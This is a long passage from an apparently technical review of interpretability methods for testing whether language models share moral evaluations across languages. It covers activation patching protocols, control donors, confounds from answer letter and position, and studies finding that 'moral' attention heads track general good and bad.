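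Suppose a Hindi story about a son who leaves his parents implies a duty that is weaker in the Spanish, Russian and Chinese versions. The average of the internal states would then reflect the weaker duty. If copying that average into an English run changed the verdict, this would be evidence that the model can use a shared representation of the case, but the average could have lost what made the Hindi verdict distinctive.

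### From words to questions

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) applied patching to whole multiple-choice questions. They first measured how closely a model's hidden states in another language match its English ones. Their Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) uses a short text with two or more possible continuations, such as "I am a cat" followed by "Meow" or "Woof". A question scores 1 if the hidden states for the French text with "Miaou" are closer to those for the English text with "Meow" than to those for the one with "Woof", and the same holds for the other continuations. Otherwise it scores 0.

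They computed the index for 24 languages on three tasks: reading comprehension, choosing a story's ending, and common-sense reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions the model answered correctly in both languages were better aligned than questions it answered correctly only in English. This held for 30 of 33 combinations of language, task and alignment measure, though only eight of the differences were statistically significant.

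The patching experiment tests whether the misalignment causes the errors. The model answered 148 of the reading questions correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. For each one, Ravisankar and colleagues copied the internal state at the next-to-last token of the English run into the Italian run. Copying the state after layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Because the state could have carried only the letter of the right option, they also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. This corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer, so the letter alone could fix about 28% of the answers.

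Results in the late layers depended on which token's state was copied. Copying the state at the last token corrected almost every answer by the final layer, but this is trivial because that state already contains the English run's answer. At the next-to-last token, the effect weakened late in the network, once the information needed from that position had already been used in the Italian run. The middle layers are therefore the informative ones. Qian and Scherrer, who used a wider set of control donors, found that answers to reading questions began to transfer at layer 17 of a 34-layer model.

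Researchers have also applied the method to multi-step problems. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) copied states between languages on two-hop questions, where answering the second question requires the answer to the first, and patched attention and neuron blocks separately. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) swapped sparse autoencoder features between written reasoning in different languages. It aligned the texts by counting back from the last token, up to 500 tokens, because the same step falls at different positions in each language.

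The Italian errors in the reading test may be failures of comprehension, which an English state may fix by supplying a better reading of the passage. An English state could change a Hindi moral verdict for the same reason, so the factual screening questions matter even more in a moral version of the test. The study copied states only from English. If the languages share one moral evaluation, copying should work in both directions, so experimenters also need to copy states into English runs.

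### When the copy crosses between two models

Experiments with separately trained models show that a successful copy does not imply that the two runs use the same mechanisms. Goldfish is a family of small models, each trained on text in a single language, so its English and German models share no parameters.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, gave the models prompts such as "The capital of France is". They took the English model's state at the name of one country and inserted it at the name of another country in the German model. The two models use different coordinates, so they first rotated the English state, using a rotation fitted on translated sentences unrelated to capitals. Across five target languages, the copied country's capital became more probable in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% for copies within a single model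 and about 50% for random states. This is a weak test, because the capital can become more probable without becoming the model's answer.

Without the rotation, the English states did worse than chance. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports better results from copying states between Goldfish models without any fitted projection. The copied states shifted predictions in sensible directions, most strongly in the early and middle layers. The two experiments used different tasks, and the direct copies in Zhou and colleagues' work covered only capitals.

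If separate models can arrive at representations that match up to a rotation, then separate evaluators inside one model could too. Copying within one model involves no rotation, so a successful copy shows that both languages use the same format in the same coordinates. That is a stronger result than a match up to rotation, but different components could still have produced the representation in each language.

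### The protocol for a moral verdict

The procedure below uses the two medicine thefts, one for a dying child and the other for resale at a profit. It assumes that the model approves of the first and condemns the second in every language. Each prompt gives the case, then the question and two lettered answers in balanced order. Every case ends with a line break because Hindi and English use different full stops.

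1. **Save the donors.** Run the resale case in English, Hindi and five other languages, such as Bengali, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Save the hidden states after every layer at two positions, the line break that ends the case and the last token of the prompt.
2. **Find the ceiling.** Copy the English resale state into the English run about the child, one layer at a time at the last token, and record the verdict score. At the line break, copy from layer j through to the last layer, as Dumas and colleagues did at the translated word.
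3. **Copy between languages.** Repeat with the Hindi resale state in the English run, then with the English state in the Hindi run. Include control donors, such as an unrelated case with the same verdict.
4. **Average over languages.** Average the resale states from the five other languages and insert the average into the English run and the Hindi run. Leave English and Hindi out of the average.
5. **Average within a language.** Do the same with five English paraphrases of the resale case, to check whether any gain comes from mixing languages or just from averaging.

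An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, so researchers should rescale the average to the typical length of a single state, as Qian and Scherrer did. Otherwise a weak effect could be due to the average's short length.

From some layer onwards, the model may already have reached its verdict at the last token, in which case a copy made there carries only the result. At the line break, the copied state describes the case, and the target run must still evaluate it. This makes the line break the more revealing position and the closer parallel to the averaging test with words. But a story has many tokens, and the model may not gather it into one state. If even an English donor at the line break fails to move the English verdict, that position does not hold the case, and a failure with Hindi donors there is not evidence about whether the two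 languages share a moral judgment.

To compare languages, researchers can divide the effect of the foreign donor by the effect of the local one:

transfer ratio = change in verdict score with the Hindi donor / change with the English donor

In an invented example, the English run about the child scores 1.2. An English resale donor lowers the score to −1.8, a change of 3.0, and a Hindi resale donor lowers it to −1.2, a change of 2.4. The transfer ratio is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. Researchers should add up each donor language's changes over all items before dividing, because an item that barely responds to the English donor can produce a very large, meaningless ratio.

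### What the average would show

Copying a case's internal states from one language into a run in another can transfer the moral verdict even if the model evaluates each language separately. A Hindi evaluator, if the model has one, is still present in the network during an English run. The copied Hindi states could activate it, and its verdict could then affect the English answer. Copying an average of the states from five languages is a better test. Each language-specific evaluator would get only a fifth of its usual input, mixed with input from four other languages, so the copy should work much less well if evaluation is separate.

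| Hypothesis | Average over five other languages | Best donor for a Hindi run |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation | Moves the verdict about as far as a same-language donor, or further | Any language does about equally well |
| Separate evaluation | Moves the verdict little or breaks the answer, even where single copies succeed | Hindi |
| Conversion into English-like states | Works from the layer where the states have become English-like | English, at least as good as Hindi |
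| Shared evaluation, different inputs | Moves the verdict towards what the five languages' assumptions imply on average | Any language, but each brings its own assumptions |

As in the word experiment, a successful average would not rule out separate evaluators, because evaluators that respond in proportion to their input could each supply a fifth of the verdict. A good transfer ratio and a successful average would make shared evaluation much more likely, but confirming it would still require removing components.

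When the languages disagree on a scenario, researchers need a variant of the experiment that uses that scenario in both runs. Suppose the model approves of a daughter's decision in English and condemns it in Hindi. Researchers can insert the average state from the other five languages into each run. If the two verdicts then match, the gap came from something in the replaced states, such as assumptions about family duty, and the later layers treat the case alike in both languages. If a gap remains, it comes from the tokens that the copy did not replace or from how the later layers evaluate the case. Copying the culture signal separately from the rest of the state can narrow down the source further.

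### Whether anyone has run it

No published study seems to have tried even the protocol's simplest step, copying a hidden state from a moral prompt in one language into a moral prompt in another. In the closest patching work, which is in English, Liga and colleagues copied attention-head outputs between two versions of the same prompt. They used 73 pairs of prompts ending in "is morally" and found heads that shifted the moral answer in all 14 models they tested.

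Studies that compare languages on moral material have used other methods. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) trained linear probes on English and Chinese text and found moral representations in the middle layers that the two languages partly share. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* compared outputs. Neither method intervenes on the network. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls it an open question whether a steering vector from English text works when the prompt is in another language.

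Llama 3.1 8B would be a natural model to start with. Liga and colleagues have located moral attention heads in it, Ravisankar and colleagues have found the layers where English states correct its answers in other languages, and the C-Voices dataset includes its ratings of the same dilemmas in several languages.

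## Checking what a copied state carried

Suppose a researcher copies a hidden state from an English run into a Hindi run, and the Hindi verdict moves towards the English one. Several things in the copied state could have caused the change. It could have carried the English verdict, or, if the English run represented the scenario more accurately, it could have carried that representation, from which the Hindi run then computed its own verdict. If the answers were lettered, it could have carried only the letter to print. The state also contained the information that the prompt was in English, so a model that is more lenient in English might have become more lenient about everything.

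The copied state may have carried only a signal for how to do the task. Researchers have isolated such signals, called function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector from translation between English and one other language also promotes correct translation into several more languages. Such a vector means roughly "translate" and contains no particular word. A state copied from a good English run could improve a poor Hindi run in the same way, without carrying any judgment of the case.

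Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Copying states into a run on "The Colosseum is in" locates where the model stores the prompt's language if the states come from "Il Colosseo è dentro", and where it processes the landmark if they come from "The Louvre is in". An English dilemma and a Hindi one can differ in language, facts, verdict and answer letter at once, so researchers need extra donor prompts that separate these differences.

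### Four donors for one translation

Qian and Scherrer designed a set of such donors for translation. Their main model was gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer Google model without chat training. They looked for sentences that it translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English. The good and bad runs used prompts containing the same sentence in different languages. They copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time, and let the model write the rest of its answer without further changes.

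They compared 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven pairs the two directions had the same output language, so copying a state could improve the content but not switch the language. Nine pairs shared only the input language, and six shared neither. Nine further contrasts used reading comprehension questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

The matched donor was the state from the good run on the same sentence. The shuffled donor came from a good run on a different sentence, so it carried the output language and the task but the wrong content. For the mean donor, Qian and Scherrer averaged the states of all the good runs and used the same vector for every sentence. The mean-difference donor was a steering vector, the average good state minus the average bad one. If all four donors have the same effect, the effect does not depend on the content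 of the sentence.

### Language first, then content

In six pairs, the good direction was into English and the bad one into another language. Qian and Scherrer scored each output from 0 to 100 by how many character sequences it shared with the English reference translation. Copying states from before layer 15 raised the score by less than 2 points. With the matched donor, the gain rose from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16, and with the shuffled donor it rose from 7.8 to 28.5. The other two donors did about as well, and between 68 and 94% of the outputs were in English. At this depth, the last-token state carried an instruction to write English, and a state from an unrelated sentence carried it just as well.

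Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. In the seven pairs with a shared output language, the matched donor from that layer improved the translation by 1.8 points and the shuffled donor worsened it by 2.4. The gap between them was 0.4 points at layer 16 and 4.4 at layer 17. The improvement is small, but the harm from the shuffled donor also suggests that content transferred, because a state that carries the content of the wrong sentence should pull the translation towards it.

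The effect was larger on the reading questions. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while the shuffled and mean donors levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24. Without any patch, accuracy was 0.10, because Qian and Scherrer selected questions that the model got wrong. A donor that made the model guess among the four options would therefore have raised accuracy to about 0.25, and without the control donors that gain would have looked like a transfer of content.

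Qian and Scherrer found evidence for the same layer using sparse autoencoder features. They divided the features active in a good run into those shared by nearly all sentences and those specific to the sentence, then removed the sentence-specific features from the donor. This improved the result by 4.6 points at layer 16 but worsened it from layer 17 on, by 18.5 points at layer 28. The features did not explain the switch to English, however. When the researchers added or removed features they had linked to particular languages, at most 5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76 to 97% for the matched, mean and mean-difference donors. For this signal, at least, inspecting features cannot replace control donors.

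The order was the same in two other models, though at different depths.

| Model | Output switches to English | Content begins to transfer | Other output languages settle | Reading accuracy at the last layer, matched / shuffled donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b (34 layers) | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | 0.87 / 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
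| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 | 0.98 / 0.23 |

The stages were less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, where the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a slight advantage at layer 13. Layer 14 is also where English states corrected this model's Italian answers in the experiment by Ravisankar and colleagues.

Copied states switched the output much less reliably to other languages than to English. In gemma-3-4b, most switches to other languages began around layers 22 to 24. When the target run was translating into Khmer, a donor from translation into Chinese changed the output language in 44% of cases. When the target run was translating into Ukrainian, a Russian donor did so in 8% of cases. An English state may therefore bring a stronger language signal into a Hindi run than a Hindi state brings into an English run, so each direction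 needs its own control donors.

Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's state, one layer at a time. They caution that a null result does not mean the model lacks a signal, because other tokens may carry it.

### Verdict, letter or position

The reading result's jump to 0.71 could come partly or wholly from a copied answer letter, a problem the translation result does not have. The questions are parallel across languages, so the matched donor comes from a run that is about to print the letter the target run needs. A shuffled donor carries the letter for some other question, which is right about a quarter of the time, and the shuffled donors reached roughly that accuracy. In the Italian experiment the copied letter accounted for less than half of the corrected answers, so it may not be the whole explanation here either.

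Moral verdicts given as letters have the same problem, and swapping the letters between the source and target prompts does not fully solve it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that models also track the chosen option's position in the list. They trained probes on hidden states from four-option questions in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they could identify the letter but not the position. The models seem to pick an option by its position and convert that into a letter later. Copying the part of the state that the probes read changed the answer only when it was done at the last token before the letter.

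A state copied from a middle layer might therefore mean "the first option", and one from a later layer might mean "X". To separate these from the verdict, researchers can insert the same donor into four versions of the target prompt. Suppose the change in the verdict score is the sum of a part due to the verdict (V), a part due to the letter (L) and a part due to the position (P). For a donor that approves, the four changes would be:

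| Target prompt, compared with the source prompt | Change in verdict score | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Same letters, same order | V + L + P | 1.5 |
| Letters swapped | V − L + P | −0.1 |
| Order reversed | V + L − P | 1.1 |
| Letters swapped and order reversed | V − L − P | −0.5 |

The letter and position terms cancel in the average, which leaves V. In the example V is 0.5, so two thirds of the change in the first row came from the letter and the position. In a real model, the contributions may not simply add, but a verdict that transfers should still give a positive average.

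Even this average can include a preference for saying yes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measured the preference for the affirmative verdict in ten frontier models, on a scale with a maximum of 1. It was strongest, at 0.42, in GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, which looked almost unbiased when the researcher only compared its answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions. A copied state could carry such a preference into the target run. Asking half the questions in terms of approval and half in terms of opposition would expose it.

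Unusual option letters can also delay the answer until later layers. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that when options had letters such as Q and Z, some models first favoured A, B, C or D and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. Researchers who use X and Y should check that their results also hold with A and B.

### Why late layers only copy the answer

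To compare patches at different layers, researchers need a common scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that a patch causes by the full distance between the two unpatched runs. In terms of verdict scores, this gives

normalised effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

The target score is the target run's score without a patch. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means the target run reached the source run's score. The effect can exceed 1, or fall below 0 if the patch moves the verdict away from the source run's.

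At the last layer, the matched donor always has an effect of 1, because the copied state already contains the source run's answer. This would happen even in a model with a separate evaluator for every language.

Copies from slightly earlier layers are nearly as uninformative. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped states between contexts that used the same word in different senses. In a Llama model, late-layer copies reproduced at least 95% of the source run's ten most probable next tokens. *Bridge Routing Heads* copied the outputs of neuron blocks between languages in two 80-layer models and found a similar late-layer effect. The copies had almost no effect in early layers, but the effect grew steeply after about layer 60 and spiked at the end.

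Researchers can use a single language to find the layer after which copying a state is no longer informative. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked a model the same question with its options in different orders, which changed the correct letter, and copied the last-token state from one version into another. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the state after layer 24 made the model print the letter from the version it was copied from, and the remaining layers mostly carried that choice forward. In a moral test, if a state copied from a Hindi prompt changes the model's response only after this point, it has transferred only the answer.

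### Controls for a moral verdict

In the previous section's example, a model approves of a daughter's decision in English and condemns it in Hindi. The English run is the source and the Hindi run is the target. Each control donor shares some properties with the matched donor.

| Donor for the Hindi run | What it carries | What it would mean if it did as well as the matched donor |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: the same case in English | Approval, the facts, English, the task signal | |
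| Same verdict: another case, approved in English | Approval, English, the task signal | The details of the case made no difference |
| Opposite verdict: another case, condemned in English | Condemnation, English, the task signal | The effect did not come from the verdict |
| Mean of many English runs | English, the task signal | English makes the model more lenient in general |
| Same language: another case, approved in Hindi | Approval, Hindi, the task signal | The verdict transfers as well within Hindi as from English |
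| Non-English source: the same case in Spanish, if approved | Approval, the facts, Spanish, the task signal | English has no special role |

The mean should come from equal numbers of approved and condemned cases, so that the verdicts cancel. Each comparison should also use all four versions of the target prompt, so that the effects of the letter and the position cancel too.

An arithmetic example shows the reasoning behind the same-verdict donor. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it starts by adding the first two and stores their sum in one hidden state. In a run on 4, 5 and 6, that state holds 9. Copying it into a run on 1, 3 and 5 should change the answer from 9 to 14, because the network now adds 9 and 5. If the state holds only the sum, a donor from a run on 2, 7 and 6 should also give 14. Likewise, if a state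 holds only approval, a donor from any approved case should have the same effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this into a general test. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain internal states are interchangeable, and the researcher swaps them to see whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

Experiments outside morality show how much the choice of donor matters. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied models that match captions to images. For Swahili captions, one model found the right image 22.1% of the time. Replacing the caption's final-token state with the one from its English translation, with three blocks of the network still to run, raised this to 69.1%. A state from an unrelated English caption cut average accuracy on five low-resource languages from 44.1% to 7.7%.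 For Swahili, states from French translations worked better than those from English ones (78.7%), so the benefit did not depend on English. An experimenter with only English donors could have concluded that the model converts Swahili into English.

States copied from other prompts are better controls than random vectors. Han and colleagues also tried random vectors of the right length, and accuracy fell to 1.6%, but a vector unlike any the model normally produces can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to content. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem when they disrupted prompts with random noise. In a test of factual recall, a group of layers looked two to five times as important when they used noise as when they swapped in the name of a similar landmark or person.

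### Reading the results

In an invented example, the unpatched Hindi run on the daughter's case has a verdict score of −1.0 and the English run has a score of 1.4. Copying the English state at some middle layer raises the Hindi score to 0.8. A state from a random other English case raises it only to −0.7. All scores are averages over the four versions of the prompt. The normalised effects are

matched: (0.8 − (−1.0)) / (1.4 − (−1.0)) = 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75

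shuffled: (−0.7 − (−1.0)) / (1.4 − (−1.0)) = 0.3 / 2.4 = 0.125

The matched patch moved the Hindi verdict three quarters of the way to the English one, while the shuffled patch, an English state from an arbitrary case, moved it one eighth of the way. Both English states carried the language signal and the task signal, so those signals can't explain the gap of 0.625. The matched patch also carried something about this case, either its facts or its verdict, that the later layers could use. The small effect of the shuffled patch may also be real, if English makes the model slightly more lenient about every case.

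That shuffled average can hide a strong transfer of verdicts. Suppose half the shuffled donors come from approved cases and raise the Hindi score to 0.7, while the other half come from condemned cases and lower it to −2.1. The average is still −0.7, but the separate effects are 0.71 and −0.46, so states from unrelated cases carry their own verdicts into the Hindi run. Researchers should report same-verdict and opposite-verdict donors separately.

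If the same-verdict donor did as well as the matched one, as it nearly does here, the copied state would carry approval and little else about the daughter. The English and Hindi runs would then share a format for the verdict at that layer. This would be limited evidence for a shared evaluation, because the earlier layers of the English run had already evaluated the donor's case, possibly with a mechanism that the Hindi run doesn't use.

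The test would be more informative if the same-verdict donor had little effect and the matched donor kept its 0.75. The later layers would then have depended on the details of the daughter's case. That would mean some of the evaluation took place after the copy, in a Hindi run working on an English representation, unless the English state had merely corrected a misreading of the Hindi. The same-verdict donors should have scores near 1.4, because a weakly approved case would move the verdict less even if the state carried only approval.

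A patch that only disrupts the model can also look like transfer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a patch pushes the model's answers towards equal probability, which improves the score whenever the model started out favouring the wrong one. In this example, a Hindi run reduced to guessing would score 0, for a normalised effect of 1.0 / 2.4, or about 0.42. Researchers can check for disruption by measuring whether the two answer letters still receive most of the probability. The opposite-verdict donor also helps, because disruption can pull a score of −1.0 towards zero but would not normally push it down to −2.1.

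A difference between donors in one case proves little, because it could come from the case's wording. Qian and Scherrer calculated the difference for each item and averaged the results, then resampled the items 10,000 times to check whether chance could explain the average. A moral test can do the same for each layer and each pair of donors. Even a same-verdict donor that works at every informative layer might carry only a general sense that something is good or bad, rather than a moral judgment.

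## Testing whether the shared components are specific to morality

Even if the copying experiments show that the same attention heads change the verdict in English and in Hindi, those heads may have little to do with morality. A head that responds to anything good or bad would favour "justified" for a merciful theft, but also "good" for a neatly trimmed hedge. Or the head might respond to the word "morally" in the English prompt and to "नैतिक रूप से" in the Hindi one. Translating the prompt keeps this cue, so a head that only detects the cue would look as if it were shared across languages.

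Liga and colleagues designed an experiment in English to distinguish these possibilities. The moral-content reading is that a component responds specifically to moral matters. The general-evaluation reading is that it takes part whenever the model judges something by any standard. The cue-word reading is that it responds to the word "morally", whatever the rest of the prompt is about.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If a general evaluator produces the verdicts in both languages, their agreement is still weak evidence that either is right. But the model would then share only a general sense of good and bad across languages, which is a weaker finding than a shared morality. If the shared component only detects the cue, finding it in both languages doesn't show how the model evaluates the case.

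### Pairs that differ in the standard at stake

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases. Each pair has a better and a worse version, which differ in one to three tokens.

| Standard | Better / worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudential (the person's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
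| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| Descriptive (nobody's conduct) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which category each was written for. For each pair, they chose the better version and scored from 0 to 3 how much each of the five standards was at stake. A pair was kept only if at least four annotators chose the intended version, at least four saw the intended class of standard, and its median moral rating was within set limits. This left 227 pairs. On the moral scale, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

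Each phrase appeared with the cue ("... is morally") and without it ("... is"). Two fixed example sentences preceded each phrase, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad, so that the model would continue with a judgment even without the cue. The score was the total probability of 14 approving words minus the total probability of 14 disapproving words. The model's preference was the difference in score between the better and the worse version of a phrase. The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

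The researchers measured a head's effect by running the worse version with that head's output copied from the better version. Comparing these effects directly between moral and control prompts is misleading. The descriptive controls also differed from the earlier set of moral pairs in their endings and answer words. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on those moral pairs than on the descriptive controls, so a direct comparison would count all 442 as specific to morality. On average, effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs as on the descriptive controls, but only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about other norms with the same ending and answer words.

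The researchers therefore converted effects into shares:

share of a head = size of its effect on a pair / summed size of all heads' effects on that pair

They took the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral on the earlier pairs, the "located heads", and computed

ratio = their share on moral pairs / their share on pairs about other norms

If the located heads account for 30% of the total effect on moral pairs and 30% on the other norms, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if every effect is twice as large on the moral pairs.

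### The heads evaluate by any standard

Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the cue (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference for moral content. The cue word doesn't explain the results for these heads either, because without "morally" they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads.

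The located heads seem to respond to how good or bad something is, somewhat more when a person is involved, rather than only to norms. They carried about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all about things. The researchers therefore wrote new descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue, the located heads carried the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms.

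The researchers may have picked the wrong heads, since they chose them by comparing moral pairs with descriptive ones. To check this, they chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with the cue and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen in the same way on the other norms favoured those norms by 1.01 and 1.12, so choosing heads on moral pairs gave no advantage.

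The models also depend on these heads. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, which removes information specific to the prompt. With the cue, this reduced the preference by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. To check that the result did not depend on their own phrases, they repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the located heads reduced the difference between the two classes by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

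The result weakens when the answer is a letter. When the models had to choose between the two versions of a pair, labeled A and B, removing the located heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%. This reduction was larger than that from every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. Answers in the lettered format recommended for cross-language tests may therefore depend partly on other heads. Researchers who use this format should locate the heads again in it instead of reusing those found with sentence completions.

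### The features mostly detect the cue

Sparse autoencoder features gave a different result. Liga and colleagues had found features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, and tested them on the new pairs. Features that respond to moral content should barely activate on a descriptive phrase, such as one about a harvest. But when the phrases ended with "morally", descriptive phrases activated the features 70 to 99% as much as moral phrases did, depending on the autoencoder. Without "morally", activation on moral phrases fell to 1 to 33% of its level with the word.

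Swapping the cue word confirmed this. "Ethically" activated the features about four fifths as much as "morally", "socially" about half as much, and "logically" about a third as much. Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had hardly more effect than using no cue, so the features respond to the word at the position where the researchers read them. The autoencoders capture little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, and these results apply only to the part they capture.

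This matters for any study that finds the same feature active on English moral prompts and on their translations. The obvious check is to remove the cue in both languages. If the overlap disappears, the feature was detecting words like "morally" in both languages.

### What is specific to morality

The models can usually identify which standard is at stake. When prompted to complete a phrase with "is a matter of", they gave the annotators' standard the highest probability of the five in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. In seven of the eight models tested, removing this information weakened moral verdicts slightly, but more than it weakened other verdicts. Removing or exchanging the direction that the Jacobian lens associates with moral words reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11%.

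Pairs can differ in topic as well as in standard. To separate the two, the researchers wrote "twins" with the same scenario but a different victim, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The models often judged the harm to others more severely. But a set of neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs affected both twins about equally, so those neurons probably track the kind of situation.

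Liga and colleagues built a steering vector for acceptability using only non-moral pairs, about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. Adding it raised all 14 models' evaluation of moral phrases. A vector built from moral pairs pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.72 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction). A "moral direction" that researchers extract in one language and add in another may therefore mostly represent good and bad in general, rather than morality specifically.

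The cue also affected how deep in the network the verdict formed. The last token reached half its final preference about 53% of the way through the network without "morally" and 67% of the way with it, or at roughly layers 17 and 21 of a 32-layer model. If the cue works differently in Hindi, the Hindi verdict could form several layers earlier or later than the English one, and a copy at a single layer could fail for that reason alone.

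### Other evidence on moral representations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about distinct moral representations. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they built a steering vector by contrasting about 200 short scenarios with breaches of social convention. They added these vectors to 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave the models a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for that foundation rose or fell steadily with the vector's strength.

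This is causal evidence that the vectors can change moral answers, but it does not establish that the effect is specific to morality. Yu and colleagues used social conventions only to build the vectors, and did not test whether adding the care vector also changes how a model judges bad manners or a risky shortcut. A vector that raised agreement with every item would also have passed the main test. A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. They steered from authority towards care and scored a questionnaire on general values, after correcting for a tendency to rate everything high. Values moved as the theory predicts in 76% of cases, with those such as benevolence rising and those such as conformity falling.

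The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. A model could have separate directions for care and loyalty that affect the weight it assigns each in its answers, and still use general mechanisms to judge a particular act. Liga and colleagues found something similar when they added the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. The models became more likely to classify a matter as moral, but their evaluations of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases all fell.

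Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral foundations on pairs of moral and neutral sentences. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the moral directions share something that the non-moral ones lack. It could be emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not control for it. The comparison also involved no intervention, so it does not show whether the model's verdicts depend on the shared component.

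Shi (2026) ran into the cue-word problem in *Rule vs. Consequence*, which studies how the framing of a question affects moral answers. Some questions were about whether an act was acceptable given a rule, and others about whether it was acceptable given its outcomes. A probe on the hidden states told the two framings apart perfectly on questions built from the same templates as its training data, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 newly written questions, the probe got 19 right, and a hand-made list of keywords got 24. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. Adding the framing direction changed verdicts in Qwen2.5 7B by about 1.7 on a log-probability scale, while two random directions of the same size changed them by 0.6 to 0.8. The direction influences the answer, but much of what it captures may be wording.

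Observing which neurons are active can settle little, as an audit of a single model shows. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were unusually active on 54 moral prompts. They labelled a neuron as ethical if its automatically written English description contained words such as "justice" or "harm". About 5% of the listed neurons qualified in every group of prompts. The highest-ranked ethical neuron was typically third by activity on trolley problems and ninth on the other prompts. When the prompt asked the model to rank moral foundations, it was 78th, although the prompt was full of moral vocabulary. The ranking is fragile, because relabelling one neuron changes the summary figures. The 5% figure also has no baseline, because the audit included no non-moral prompts for comparison.

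| Study | Intervention | Non-moral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | Copied and removed head outputs, removed features and directions, added directions | Four other norms and descriptive phrases |
| Yu and colleagues | Added foundation vectors and features | Social conventions, only to build the vectors |
| Shi | Added directions for framing and for verdict | None for the steering, apart from random directions |
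| Reblitz-Richardson | None | Matched non-moral concepts |
| Dasdan and colleagues | None | None |

All five studies used English prompts. Yu and colleagues warn that their vectors may not transfer to other languages, and Liga and colleagues list their use of short English phrases as a limitation. Their result makes it likely that any evaluation a model shares across languages is general rather than specific to morality, but nobody has tested this in a second language.

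### Controls for a second language

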